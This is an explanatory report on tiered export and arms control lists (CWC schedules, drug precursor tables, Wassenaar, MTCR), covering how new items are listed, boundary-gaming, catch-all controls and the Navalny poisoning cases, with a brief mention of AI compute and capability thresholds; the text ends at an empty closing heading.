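# How tiered control lists handle new items and deliberate avoidance, and what this implies for AI capability tiers

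## What a tiered control list is and what each tier requires

A control list is an annex to a treaty, a law or an agreement between governments that names goods, chemicals or technologies and attaches duties to them. Many control lists are divided into levels, called tiers, with stricter duties at higher tiers. Governments have tiered lists for chemicals that could be used as weapons, for the ingredients of illegal drugs, for missiles, and for dual-use items, which are goods, materials, software or technology with both civilian and military uses.

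Lawmakers and technology companies have recently built schemes of the same form for artificial intelligence (AI) models. In some, legal duties apply when a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, exceeds a set amount called the compute threshold. Others move a model into a stricter tier when it reaches a capability threshold, which is a described ability such as giving substantial help with building a weapon.

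The older lists have been in use for decades, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, offers a clear recent example of items being added to a tier. A schedule is a list annexed to a treaty or law, whose entries carry a fixed set of duties. The CWC has three schedules, of which Schedule 1 is the strictest. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, effective 7 June 2020. This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty began, according to Rautenbach and Kumar in *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Both work at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that runs the treaty.

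Suppose a laboratory was making 150 grams a year of one of those chemicals for medical research. On 6 June 2020 the chemical was still an unlisted item, one that no entry on the relevant list covers, and at that scale the laboratory was not subject to declarations or inspections. The chemical was added to the list the next day. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), the laboratory's government then had to notify the OPCW of any transfer of the chemical to another member state. If the work was to continue into 2021, the government also had to declare the laboratory by 2 October 2020, conclude an agreement with the OPCW on how inspections would run, and admit a first inspection as soon as possible. A report on everything made since 7 June was due the following March. The OPCW's staff had to work out some of these dates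 themselves, because the treaty has no timetable for a facility that is already making a chemical when it is listed.

National law passes these duties on to companies. In the United States, the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) records that the Commerce Department added the new entries to its own copy of Schedule 1 and left the declaration, notice and inspection rules unchanged. A company may make a Schedule 1 chemical only for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. If it makes more than 100 grams a year, it must file annual declarations, obtain government approval and accept OPCW inspections, and it must give 200 days' notice before opening a new facility on that scale. It must report every import and export in advance, and it may not trade the chemical with countries outside the treaty.

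Making any of these chemicals as a weapon was already illegal before they were listed. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Listing the chemicals made them subject to routine outside checks.

### The three CWC schedules

Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors, which are chemicals used to make other chemicals. An entry may be a single chemical or a family listing, which covers every member of a described group. The OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) explains that families let regulators cover related chemicals without listing each one.

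The schedules group chemicals by how dangerous they are to the treaty's aims and how much ordinary industry depends on them. Schedule 1 holds agents such as sarin and ricin, which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, such as in inks, flame retardants and medicines, but industry does not make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry may make in bulk. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, phosgene, a choking gas that armies have used as a weapon, is also a raw material for plastics, and another Schedule 3 chemical is found in shampoo.

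The treaty tightly limits the quantity of Schedule 1 chemicals. Under the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne a year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmacy and protection, such as testing gas masks and alarms. Production must take place in a single small facility, with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each. The state may also approve one other site for protective work and additional sites for research, medical or pharmaceutical work, each limited to 10 kilograms a year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt from declaration and inspection, but the exemption doesn't cover protective work.

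Every other Schedule 1 facility faces systematic inspection through visits and on-site monitoring instruments. The government must declare a new facility 180 days before it starts work, then report each year on the past year's activity and forecast the next year's. A member state may transfer a Schedule 1 chemical only to another member state. Both governments must tell the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country. The one exception to the 30-day rule is for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in diagnostics. If a transfer is for medical or diagnostic purposes and contains 5 milligrams or less, the governments can give notice on the day.

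Schedule 2 relies on declarations and has no overall cap. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* gives the amounts that trigger a declaration. A plant site must declare if in a year it makes, processes or consumes more than 1 kilogram of a toxic chemical that the schedule marks with an asterisk, 100 kilograms of any other toxic chemical in part A, or 1 tonne of a precursor in part B. Inspection begins at ten times those amounts. A site can receive at most two routine inspections a year, each of up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, with at least 48 hours' warning. Since April 2000 members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members.

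The thresholds for Schedule 3 are far higher and apply only to production, so a factory that only consumes the chemical does not have to make a plant declaration. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* gives the thresholds as 30 tonnes a year for declaration and 200 tonnes for inspection. Plants report their output in broad ranges instead of exact figures. The OPCW picks sites by weighted random selection, gives 120 hours' notice and normally stays no longer than 24 hours. Exports to non-members remain legal if the receiving state certifies the use, the user and the quantity, and promises not to pass the chemical on.

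A broad tier below the schedules covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. These plants must also file declarations if they make more than 200 tonnes a year in total, or more than 30 tonnes a year of any one chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

### Drug precursors, dual-use goods and missiles

The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking sorts precursors into Table I and Table II, which differ much less than the CWC schedules do. The WTO's *International Drug Control Conventions*, a chapter by the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the drug treaties, counted 33 chemicals in the two tables at the end of January 2023. For all of them, governments must monitor international trade, require proper labels and papers, and seize a shipment when there is enough evidence that it is bound for illicit drug production. For Table I chemicals, if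 an importing country has asked for pre-export notices, the exporting country must also send it the details of each shipment before the goods leave, so that officials there can check whether the buyer is genuine. The notice is voluntary for Table II, but most exporting countries send it anyway, so moving a chemical from Table II to Table I may change less in practice than one would expect from the treaty text. National licensing varies more, with some countries issuing one general permit to a trader and others requiring a separate permit for each shipment.

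The Wassenaar Arrangement is a politically binding agreement, not a treaty, among 42 states on exports of conventional arms and dual-use items. According to the WTO's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the dual-use list has more than 1,000 items in nine categories, from special materials to aerospace. It contains a Sensitive List, which in turn contains a Very Sensitive List. Members apply export controls to everything on the dual-use list, but each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence. The higher tiers mainly change what governments report to one another. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* describes reports every six months on transfers and refusals of certain dual-use items to countries outside the group, with shorter deadlines in some cases.

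The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) require members to report undercutting only for items on the Sensitive and Very Sensitive lists. If one member refuses a licence and another approves an essentially identical sale within three years, the second must inform all the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. The second member can still make the sale, so the rule discourages undercutting by exposing it but is much weaker than a ban.

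A government can still attach stricter consequences to an international tier. According to an archived US guide for exporters, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, members promised "extreme vigilance" over licences for very sensitive items, and the United States carried out this promise by removing those items from five of its licence exceptions, apart from certain exports to the European Union, Japan and Canada.

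The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group of 35 states that dates from 1987, defines its upper tier, Category I, by payload and range. This tier covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and engines. The group's guidelines set a strong presumption that members will refuse to export any of these, whatever the buyer's purpose, and rule out exporting factories to make them. Category II covers other missiles and drones, as well as propellants, materials and electronics, many of which have civilian uses. Members weigh these exports case by case.

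| List | Tiers | What places an item in a tier | What the tier triggers | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC schedules | Schedules 1, 2 and 3 | Risk to the treaty's aims, set against ordinary commercial use | **1:** one-tonne cap, approved sites, systematic inspection. **2:** declaration and inspection above set amounts, no trade with non-members. **3:** the same at much higher amounts, end-use certificates for non-members | CWC member states |
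| 1988 UN drug trafficking convention | Tables I and II | Role in illicit drug production, set against lawful use | **Both:** trade monitoring, labels, records, seizure. **I:** pre-export notice where the importing state asks | UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, at the request of a member state or the INCB |
| Wassenaar dual-use list | Basic, Sensitive, Very Sensitive | Military importance of the item | **All:** national export controls. **Sensitive:** fuller reporting, notice of undercutting. **Very Sensitive:** also "extreme vigilance" | The 42 participating states, by consensus |
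| MTCR annex | Categories I and II | Range and payload for complete systems; a named entry for parts and materials | **I:** strong presumption of refusal. **II:** case-by-case licensing | MTCR member states, by consensus |

### Why regulators use lists

A company needs to know whether a duty applies before it builds a plant or signs a contract, and it can look this up in a published list. A recital to a European Union regulation on dual-use exports, which EU Monitor reproduces, calls common lists "essential elements for an effective export control regime". It matters that the lists are common because the Wassenaar rule on undercutting works only if both governments can tell that they are looking at the same item. National lists often keep the international tiers. In its export control list, the UK government (2025) prints a code beside entries that come from an international regime, so exporters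 can see whether an item belongs to the CWC, the MTCR, or the basic, Sensitive or Very Sensitive part of the Wassenaar list.

Customs officers also need names, because they see paperwork far more often than laboratory analyses. The 1988 drug convention requires shipping documents to give each precursor's name exactly as it appears in the tables, along with the quantity and the parties to the sale, and traders must keep their records for at least two years. The CWC schedules let the OPCW compare what one country says it exported with what another says it imported, but the figures have failed to match for years. Rautenbach and Kumar attribute this partly to weak national laws, clerical errors, goods that leave in December and arrive in January, disagreement over how to report mixtures, and the lack of a shared meaning for "import" and "export". In 2008 the member states agreed on a definition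 of both words for these declarations.

Tiers are a way to ration scarce inspectors. Without them, the OPCW would have to give the same attention to a plant that makes a shampoo ingredient as to a laboratory that makes nerve agents. For Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted organic chemicals together, the treaty limits a country's inspections each year to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 sites at most 20, or one for every 50 sites. India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC) tells companies in *Thresholds* that not every unit that files a declaration is open to inspection. For many plants, being in a low tier means filling in a form once or twice a year and having a small chance of a visit.

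This precision also makes the list easier to avoid, because anyone who can see where an entry stops can plan around it. Boundary-gaming is designing or describing an item so that it falls just outside a tier while keeping most of what the tier was meant to control. Many governments therefore back their lists with a catch-all control, a licence requirement for unlisted items that depends on the end use or the end user. This makes the rules somewhat less certain for exporters, who must now find out what the customer intends to do with the goods.

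## How a new item is placed in a tier

A new chemical or product can come under a control list in two ways. If an existing entry describes a group of items that includes it, the duties apply as soon as someone makes it. Otherwise, governments have to write a new entry and choose a tier for it.

### The CWC's criteria

Under the guidelines in the *Annex on Chemicals* of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), member states choose a chemical's tier by considering its history as a weapon, how dangerous it is, how directly it leads to a weapon if it is a precursor, and how much lawful industry uses it.

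| What member states consider | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon | No criterion | Someone has produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon |
| Danger | "High risk": its toxicity and other properties *would* enable use as a weapon, or it closely resembles a toxic chemical already in Schedule 1 | "Significant risk": its properties *could* enable such use | "Risk": its properties *might* enable such use |
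| Role as a precursor | Used in the final stage of making a toxic Schedule 1 chemical | Used in a final-stage reaction, or important in production, for a chemical in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 part A | Important in producing a chemical in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 part B |
| Lawful use | Little or none | Industry does not make it in large commercial quantities | Industry may make it in large commercial quantities |

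Chemicals are sorted from Schedule 1 down. The Schedule 2 criteria for toxic chemicals apply only to those not in Schedule 1, and the Schedule 3 criteria apply only to chemicals not in Schedule 1 or 2.

The criteria can conflict, as they do for phosgene. It would qualify for Schedule 1 if its history as a weapon were the only criterion. But the plastics industry depends on it, so it cannot meet the Schedule 1 criterion of "little or no use" for lawful purposes. It fits the Schedule 3 wording about large commercial quantities and is listed there. Schedule 1's cap of one tonne per country would have ended its use in plastics. A chemical's tier reflects its danger weighed against the burden of controlling it, so the schedules do not rank chemicals by how deadly they are.

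The treaty does not set weights for the criteria. Member states must take them "into account", but the guidelines contain no toxicity figure, no scoring system and no tonnage at which a commercial quantity becomes large. Two governments could apply them honestly to the same chemical and disagree. A really new chemical also has no market yet, so on the lawful-use criterion it looks like a Schedule 1 chemical, even if industry would eventually have found a use for it.

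The guidelines on danger allow member states to list a chemical before it has been used in an attack or fully tested. A chemical can qualify for Schedule 1 if its structure is closely related to that of a listed toxic chemical and it "has, or can be expected to have, comparable properties". The same reasoning supports listing whole families of chemicals, as member states did with the nerve agents they added in 2019.

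### Four ways to write an entry

Once governments have chosen a tier, they still have to describe the item. The campaign group Privacy International writes in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that the wording must be broad enough to cover a product and its variants, but specific enough to avoid covering other products by accident. Drafters have four main ways to do this, and each fails in a different way.

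An entry **by name** covers one identified thing, such as ricin in the CWC. The United States even lists a commercial-sounding product, the "XBS Epoxy system", a material for hiding critical components from X-ray and terahertz imaging, according to *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. A company can quickly check whether an item is named, but the entry misses everything else, including a close relative that does the same job. It seldom covers the wrong item, but it does cover innocent uses of the right one, such as saxitoxin in medical diagnosis.

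A listing by family covers even chemicals that nobody had made when the drafters wrote it. According to a notice from India's treaty authority, the NACWC, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a reference book for declarations, contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that governments declared between 1997 and 2023. Of these, 84 are Schedule 1 chemicals newly added to the annex, although the 2019 decisions added only four entries. Looking up a member of a family is harder than looking up a name, so the handbook indexes each chemical by its schedule, entry and registry number, or by an OPCW code where no registry number exists.

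A family listing does not cover chemicals just outside the described group, however dangerous they are. It can also include chemicals that are harmless or medically useful, because it is based on the assumption that related chemicals behave alike. Legislators accept the same trade-off when they control a whole class of drugs.

Drafters can also use a **measured property**, such as the range and payload that put a rocket in the MTCR's top category. The measurement settles most arguments about whether an item falls under the entry. However, it is only a stand-in for what governments worry about, so an item below the limit may be nearly as useful to an army as one above it, and manufacturers have a reason to stay just below. The limit also begins to catch ordinary goods as technology improves. In 2017, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement raised one of the limits for computers from 16 to 29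 "weighted teraflops", a measure of peak calculating speed, and a related limit for software from 8 to 15, according to that year's *Summary of Changes*.

Encryption is an older case. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, recount that in 1998 the members brought "strong" encryption under control and measured strength by key length. Shorter keys stayed off the list at the request of the United States and its technology industry. Key length is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the customer is a bank or an army, and by then banks and other businesses wanted strong encryption too. In 2000 the European Union abolished these controls among its own members, and the United States later dropped them for exports to the EU and several other countries.

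The remaining method is to describe an item **by function**, or what it does. A functional entry can cover new products without amendment, which makes it attractive for software, where there may be no physical property to measure. But it misses products that achieve the same result in a way the drafters did not describe. It also catches products that do the same thing for a different purpose, which caused the Wassenaar members trouble for years.

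### The intrusion-software entry

After the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013, the British and French governments negotiated two additions to the Wassenaar dual-use list, one covering systems for monitoring internet traffic and the other concerning "intrusion software" (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

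The second entry works in two steps, as Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) describe in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"*. It first defines intrusion software as code that someone has written or altered specifically to hide from monitoring tools or get past a device's protections. The code must also either extract data or change a program's normal path so that the program carries out outside instructions. The entry then controls the systems, equipment and programs that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The members were aiming at the toolkits that companies sell to police and intelligence agencies.

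The entry did affect some of the intended companies. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a firm that sold exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), announced it would now supply only approved government agencies in approved countries.

People who defend computers do many of the same things as people who attack them. To stop malware, a security program may alter how other programs run. Penetration testers break into a client's network, with permission, to find its weak points. A researcher who discovers a flaw often writes a working exploit to prove the flaw is real, then sends the exploit to the software's maker, who may be in another country.

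The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the US plan for carrying out the agreement, showed this overlap clearly. It listed penetration-testing products among the controlled items and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers among the controlled technology. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada. The Bureau would, by default, refuse a licence for any product that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. It also proposed removing an exception that had let companies export mass-market software freely.

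The American proposal drew almost 300 comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), critics objected that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the control on technology "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". The proposal was partly at fault because it went further than the Wassenaar text in places, but Hinck notes that security companies also objected to the underlying definition.

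The computer scientist Bratus (2015) made a more basic criticism in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*. Export regulators like to judge a technology by its technical features alone, so that they don't have to judge anyone's intentions. Bratus argued that this approach fails for software. The objection is strong here because attack and defence both involve the acts in the definition, such as evading a monitor or redirecting a program.

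The United States abandoned its proposal and went back to the other members. Its negotiators failed to get narrower wording in December 2016 but partly succeeded a year later. The members limited the controls on equipment and software to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, replacing vaguer language about operating or communicating with it. They excluded products that only provide basic software updates. They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting and fixing flaws) or "cyber incident response" (dealing with an attack).

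These changes left the definition of intrusion software in place. Hinck doubted whether they did enough for legitimate security tools that serve neither of the two exempt purposes. The changes also made the entry depend on intent again, so the same file can be listed or unlisted depending on why its owner sends it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explains that technology for developing intrusion software is generally listed, but not when someone exports it for disclosure or incident response. The US rule also added a licence exception for most destinations, which an exporter loses if there is reason to know that the customer will break into systems without the owner's permission. The Bureau did not publish that rule until October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement.

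The entry on internet monitoring, from the same 2013 meeting, attracted far fewer comments. One likely reason is that it covers only items that have every characteristic in the description. The Bureau says the entry is meant for systems that handle the traffic of a whole city or country, and does not cover firewalls or ordinary network security products. Requiring several functions together makes a functional entry much narrower, but it also makes the drafters more likely to leave out something they wanted to control.

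### The status of an unlisted item

Under most export controls, a new item is free to export until it is listed, even while governments argue about the wording. US law labels such an item EAR99, meaning that the Export Administration Regulations apply to it but the Commerce Control List does not specify it. Companies can sell most EAR99 goods abroad without a licence, although an embargo, a sanctioned buyer or a catch-all control may still prevent a sale.

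New medicines, by contrast, are kept off the market by default. In the United States, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. The company has to produce the evidence, and delay costs it money. With a control list, officials have to discover the item, make the case against it and agree on an entry, and anyone may trade it until they do.

A free-until-listed system tends to let dangerous items through before they are listed, while a system of prior approval tends to hold back harmless ones. Requiring prior approval for all exports would hold back an enormous number of harmless items, since officials would have to clear every new machine part and computer program before its first shipment. Governments have used something closer to prior approval in narrow fields such as encryption. The Bureau's 2015 proposal noted that products with encryption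 had to meet separate registration, review and reporting requirements, even though most of them could then be exported under a licence exception.

### Holding categories

A government can shorten the gap with a temporary entry. In April 2012, the United States created a series of temporary entries, 0Y521, for items it wants to control but that no existing entry describes. The "Y" stands for a letter from A to E that indicates the type of item, so 0D521 is software and 0C521 is materials.

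The Commerce Department decides which items to list, but the Departments of Defense and State must agree. They must find that the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) requires exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada, and officials review each application individually. The only licence exception is for certain shipments by or to the US government. A listing can take effect on the day it is published, before the public comments on it.

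This faster classification lasts only one year. The Bureau may extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the item to an international group such as Wassenaar. Any extension beyond three years requires the Under Secretary for Industry and Security to determine that it is in the country's national security or foreign policy interest. If nobody extends the classification or moves the item to a permanent entry, it becomes EAR99. Wassenaar members sometimes set expiry dates too. In 2017 they agreed to one aerospace entry for only two years and extended the expiry date of another.

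The series worked as planned for equipment for making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the equipment a temporary classification in August 2016, according to its *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls on nuclear goods, accepted the American proposal in June 2017. The equipment received a permanent entry in April 2018, 20 months after the temporary one.

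On 6 January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) placed some software for analysing geospatial imagery under 0D521. The entry is narrow and defines the software by what it does. It covers software that trains a neural network to find objects in geospatial images, but only if the software does all four of these things: lets the user mark examples of an object through a graphical interface, evens out differences of scale, colour and rotation between those examples, trains the network on them, and uses the network to find the object in other images.

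The United States sent a proposal to Wassenaar within the first year, but the pandemic kept the members from meeting formally in 2020, and their limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. To let negotiations continue, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the control in January 2021, and its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended it again until 6 January 2023.

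There is no sign of a third extension. In June 2026 the regulation still contained the entry, with the 2023 date and no amendment since January 2022. The Bureau deleted the tritium equipment from the temporary table when it got a permanent entry, so the imagery software's continued presence there suggests that the software never got a permanent entry. By the terms of its entry, the software has been unlisted since January 2023. The XBS Epoxy system is also still in the table, with an expiry date of November 2016. An exporter who reads only the descriptions could easily think both controls are still in force.

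## Rules that cover items no list names

Governments have catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items, because drafters cannot foresee every item that will matter. Since the US entry for geospatial imagery software expired in January 2023, for instance, exporters have been able to sell the software to most buyers without a licence, but they still need one if they know that the buyer will use it in, for example, a missile programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) goes further and bans any toxic chemical, listed or not, that someone intends to use as a weapon.

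### The general purpose criterion, clause by clause

Article II of the CWC starts by defining a toxic chemical very broadly, as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". This includes chlorine and, at a high enough dose, many medicines. The definition applies regardless of the chemical's origin or how it was made, so it covers poisons from plants and animals as well as those from factories. A precursor is any chemical that takes part in any stage of making a toxic chemical.

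The article then treats all of these as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. The permitted purposes fall under four heads:

- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

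The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so good intentions alone are not enough. Outsiders can check types and quantities without knowing what the holder intends. A hospital can explain a few grams of a poison as research material, but not half a tonne.

The rest of the definition covers hardware. Munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons, as does equipment specifically designed for use directly with them. The parts of the definition apply "together or separately", so an empty shell designed to carry nerve agent is a chemical weapon, and so is the agent without the shell.

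Of the four permitted purposes, law enforcement has caused the most argument. The tear gas CS, a riot control agent, is on no schedule. Police may use it against a riot, but Article I forbids riot control agents as a method of warfare. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that CS has been found several times in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine. In 2021, the member states also decided that using aerosolised drugs that act on the central nervous system does not count as law enforcement.

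Article II binds governments, and the treaty requires each of them to apply the ban to people and companies through criminal law. Some countries copy the definition into a statute, while Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* act gives the whole treaty the force of law.

### Prohibition and inspection are separate questions

The three schedules open with a warning that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They only identify chemicals for verification, meaning routine declarations and inspections.

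If the schedules defined chemical weapons, a government could make a new poison and hold it lawfully until the other members agreed to list it. But inspectors couldn't rely on the wide definition in Article II to decide where to go, because no organisation could visit everyone who makes something harmful. The ban is therefore as wide as the drafters could make it, while routine checks cover a short list, so a chemical can be prohibited even if no one routinely looks for it.

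| Situation | Prohibited? | Routine declaration and inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory makes 150 grams a year of a Schedule 1 chemical for medical research | No | Yes |
| A plastics plant makes 500 tonnes a year of phosgene | No | Yes, though a visit in any one year is unlikely |
| Police hold CS for riot control | No | The government declares which agents it holds, but there are no routine inspections |
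| An army uses CS in battle | Yes | The same as for the police |
| Someone holds a few grams of an unlisted nerve agent in order to kill | Yes | No |

The last row needs a qualification. Article III requires every government to declare all its chemical weapons, and Article I requires it to destroy them. Both duties use the wide definition, so they cover unlisted chemicals too. But a government hiding a weapon will not declare it, and there is little routine checking of unlisted chemicals that might expose the lie. Even the treaty's broad bottom tier, for plants making unlisted organic chemicals, applies only to output far larger than a poisoner would need. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026), by the legal scholar Barry de Vries, notes that many toxins (poisons that living things produce) are outside the routine checks for this reason.

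In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), Kelle argued that lists have inherent limits as a way to implement a general ban. Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, wanted the member states to reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion at their May 2023 review conference, which ended without an agreed final document.

### The unlisted nerve agent of 2020

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight within Russia on 20 August 2020. The 2019 additions to Schedule 1, which included some of the nerve agents known as Novichoks, had taken effect less than eleven weeks earlier. German, French and Swedish laboratories each concluded that a nerve agent had poisoned Navalny. The OPCW collected its own samples in Germany in early September and confirmed the result on 6 October. Masterson (2020) reports in *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* that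 the agent was structurally similar to chemicals in Schedule 1 but was not one of the 2019 additions.

The poisoning was prohibited despite this gap in the list. The OPCW treated it as a use of chemical weapons, which it called "wholly contrary" to the legal norms of the international community. The gap did affect oversight. Masterson writes that relatives left out of the schedule were "technically not subject to declaration and destruction". That is right for a laboratory with a lawful reason to work with them, but a state that kept one as a weapon would still have had to declare and destroy it under Articles I and III.

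The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, publicly denied that Russia was developing chemical weapons and said it was fully complying with the treaty. Russia had asked the OPCW on 1 October to send experts to work with its own, but the two sides never agreed on terms. Arms Control Today's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* recounts that a year later a group of member states asked why Russia could not accept the standard conditions for a visit. Russia replied within days with its own questions for the OPCW and four European governments. In a statement to the OPCW, the Russian Federation (2021) called the demands "completely unfounded, hypocritical" and said it would cooperate once Germany, France and Sweden handed over the evidence it had requested.

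The OPCW had identified the poison but did not formally find Russia in breach of the treaty. It had no mandate to name a culprit. In 2018 the member states told the OPCW's staff to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and in March 2026 the Director-General stressed that doing the same in any other country would require a new decision by the members. The European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on Russian officials for the 2020 poisoning.

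### Epibatidine and the dispute over which treaty applies

Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. Russia said the death was natural. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of poisoning him. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026) reported that analyses of samples from Navalny had "conclusively confirmed" epibatidine, a toxin that is found in South American poison dart frogs and is not on any CWC schedule. The governments were slightly less certain about the cause of death, and the Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* quotes them as calling poisoning "highly likely". They attributed it to the Russian state because Navalny was in its custody, and told the OPCW that Russia had broken the CWC.

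Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, "categorically rejected" the accusation, according to Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations*. He also argued that the OPCW should not discuss epibatidine or similar toxins because they belong under a different treaty, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC).

The jurisdictional argument matters because the BTWC has no inspectors and no body like the OPCW. A member that suspects a breach can ask for consultations, which are voluntary, or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* points out that a complaint would also give Russia access to the evidence behind it.

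The OPCW's Director-General answered the legal point in a letter to the five governments on 2 March. Article II covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity, "regardless of its origin or method of production", so it makes no difference whether the poison came from a frog or a laboratory. The Director-General later reminded the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing body, that Schedule 1 already includes two other toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Those entries would make no sense if toxins were outside the CWC. The CWC also leaves each member's duties under the BTWC intact, so both treaties can apply to the same act.

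Russia's reading is very hard to reconcile with the text. But this settles only whether the OPCW may take up the case, not how Navalny died or who was responsible. In 2020 the OPCW had its own samples, whereas in March 2026 the Director-General described the second case as a conclusion of "national investigations" and the toxin as "reportedly identified". Russia has pressed this point. On the day of the accusation, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said Russia would comment once there were laboratory results and formulas to look at.

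The accusers have also relied on the exception in Article II. The Czech Republic (2026) told the Council that there was no "plausible benign explanation" for the toxin's presence, in effect saying that no permitted purpose could account for it. Speaking for Germany, Korczynski (2026) went further in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, alleging that the case revealed a second undeclared chemical weapons programme alongside the Novichok one. That allegation depends on the duty to declare unlisted weapons, and one poisoning is weak public evidence of a whole programme. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that the toxin had probably come from an ordinary chemical laboratory.

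On 5 March the five governments made a formal request under Article IX, which lets a member ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another member. The Council's chair forwarded the request the same day. The treaty allows ten days for an answer, and the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) shows that Russia replied on 13 March. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records no finding on the substance. The Council kept the case open by deciding "to remain seized of the matter".

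The accusers could still ask for further explanations or call for a special session of all the members. They could also demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site in the accused country. No state has ever requested one, and Blum doubted it would achieve much here, since traces in a laboratory could easily disappear before the inspectors arrived.

The case has not since moved past accusation and denial. РИА Новости's *Запад наращивает дезинформационную кампанию против России, заявил постпред* (2026), a Russian state agency report from the Council's July session, quotes Tarabrin dismissing both the Novichok and frog-poison accounts as exotic inventions based on classified data. Lenta.ru's *Россия ответила на обвинения в применении химоружия* (2026) reports that in late November Tarabrin's deputy said nobody had offered proof for any of the chemical weapons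 accusations against Russia.

Russia has faced some political consequences at the OPCW. It lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023, after invading Ukraine, and failed to regain it in the next two years. *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that Russia failed again on 24 November 2026, when Estonia and Poland won the seats for Eastern Europe.

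### Catch-all export controls in the European Union

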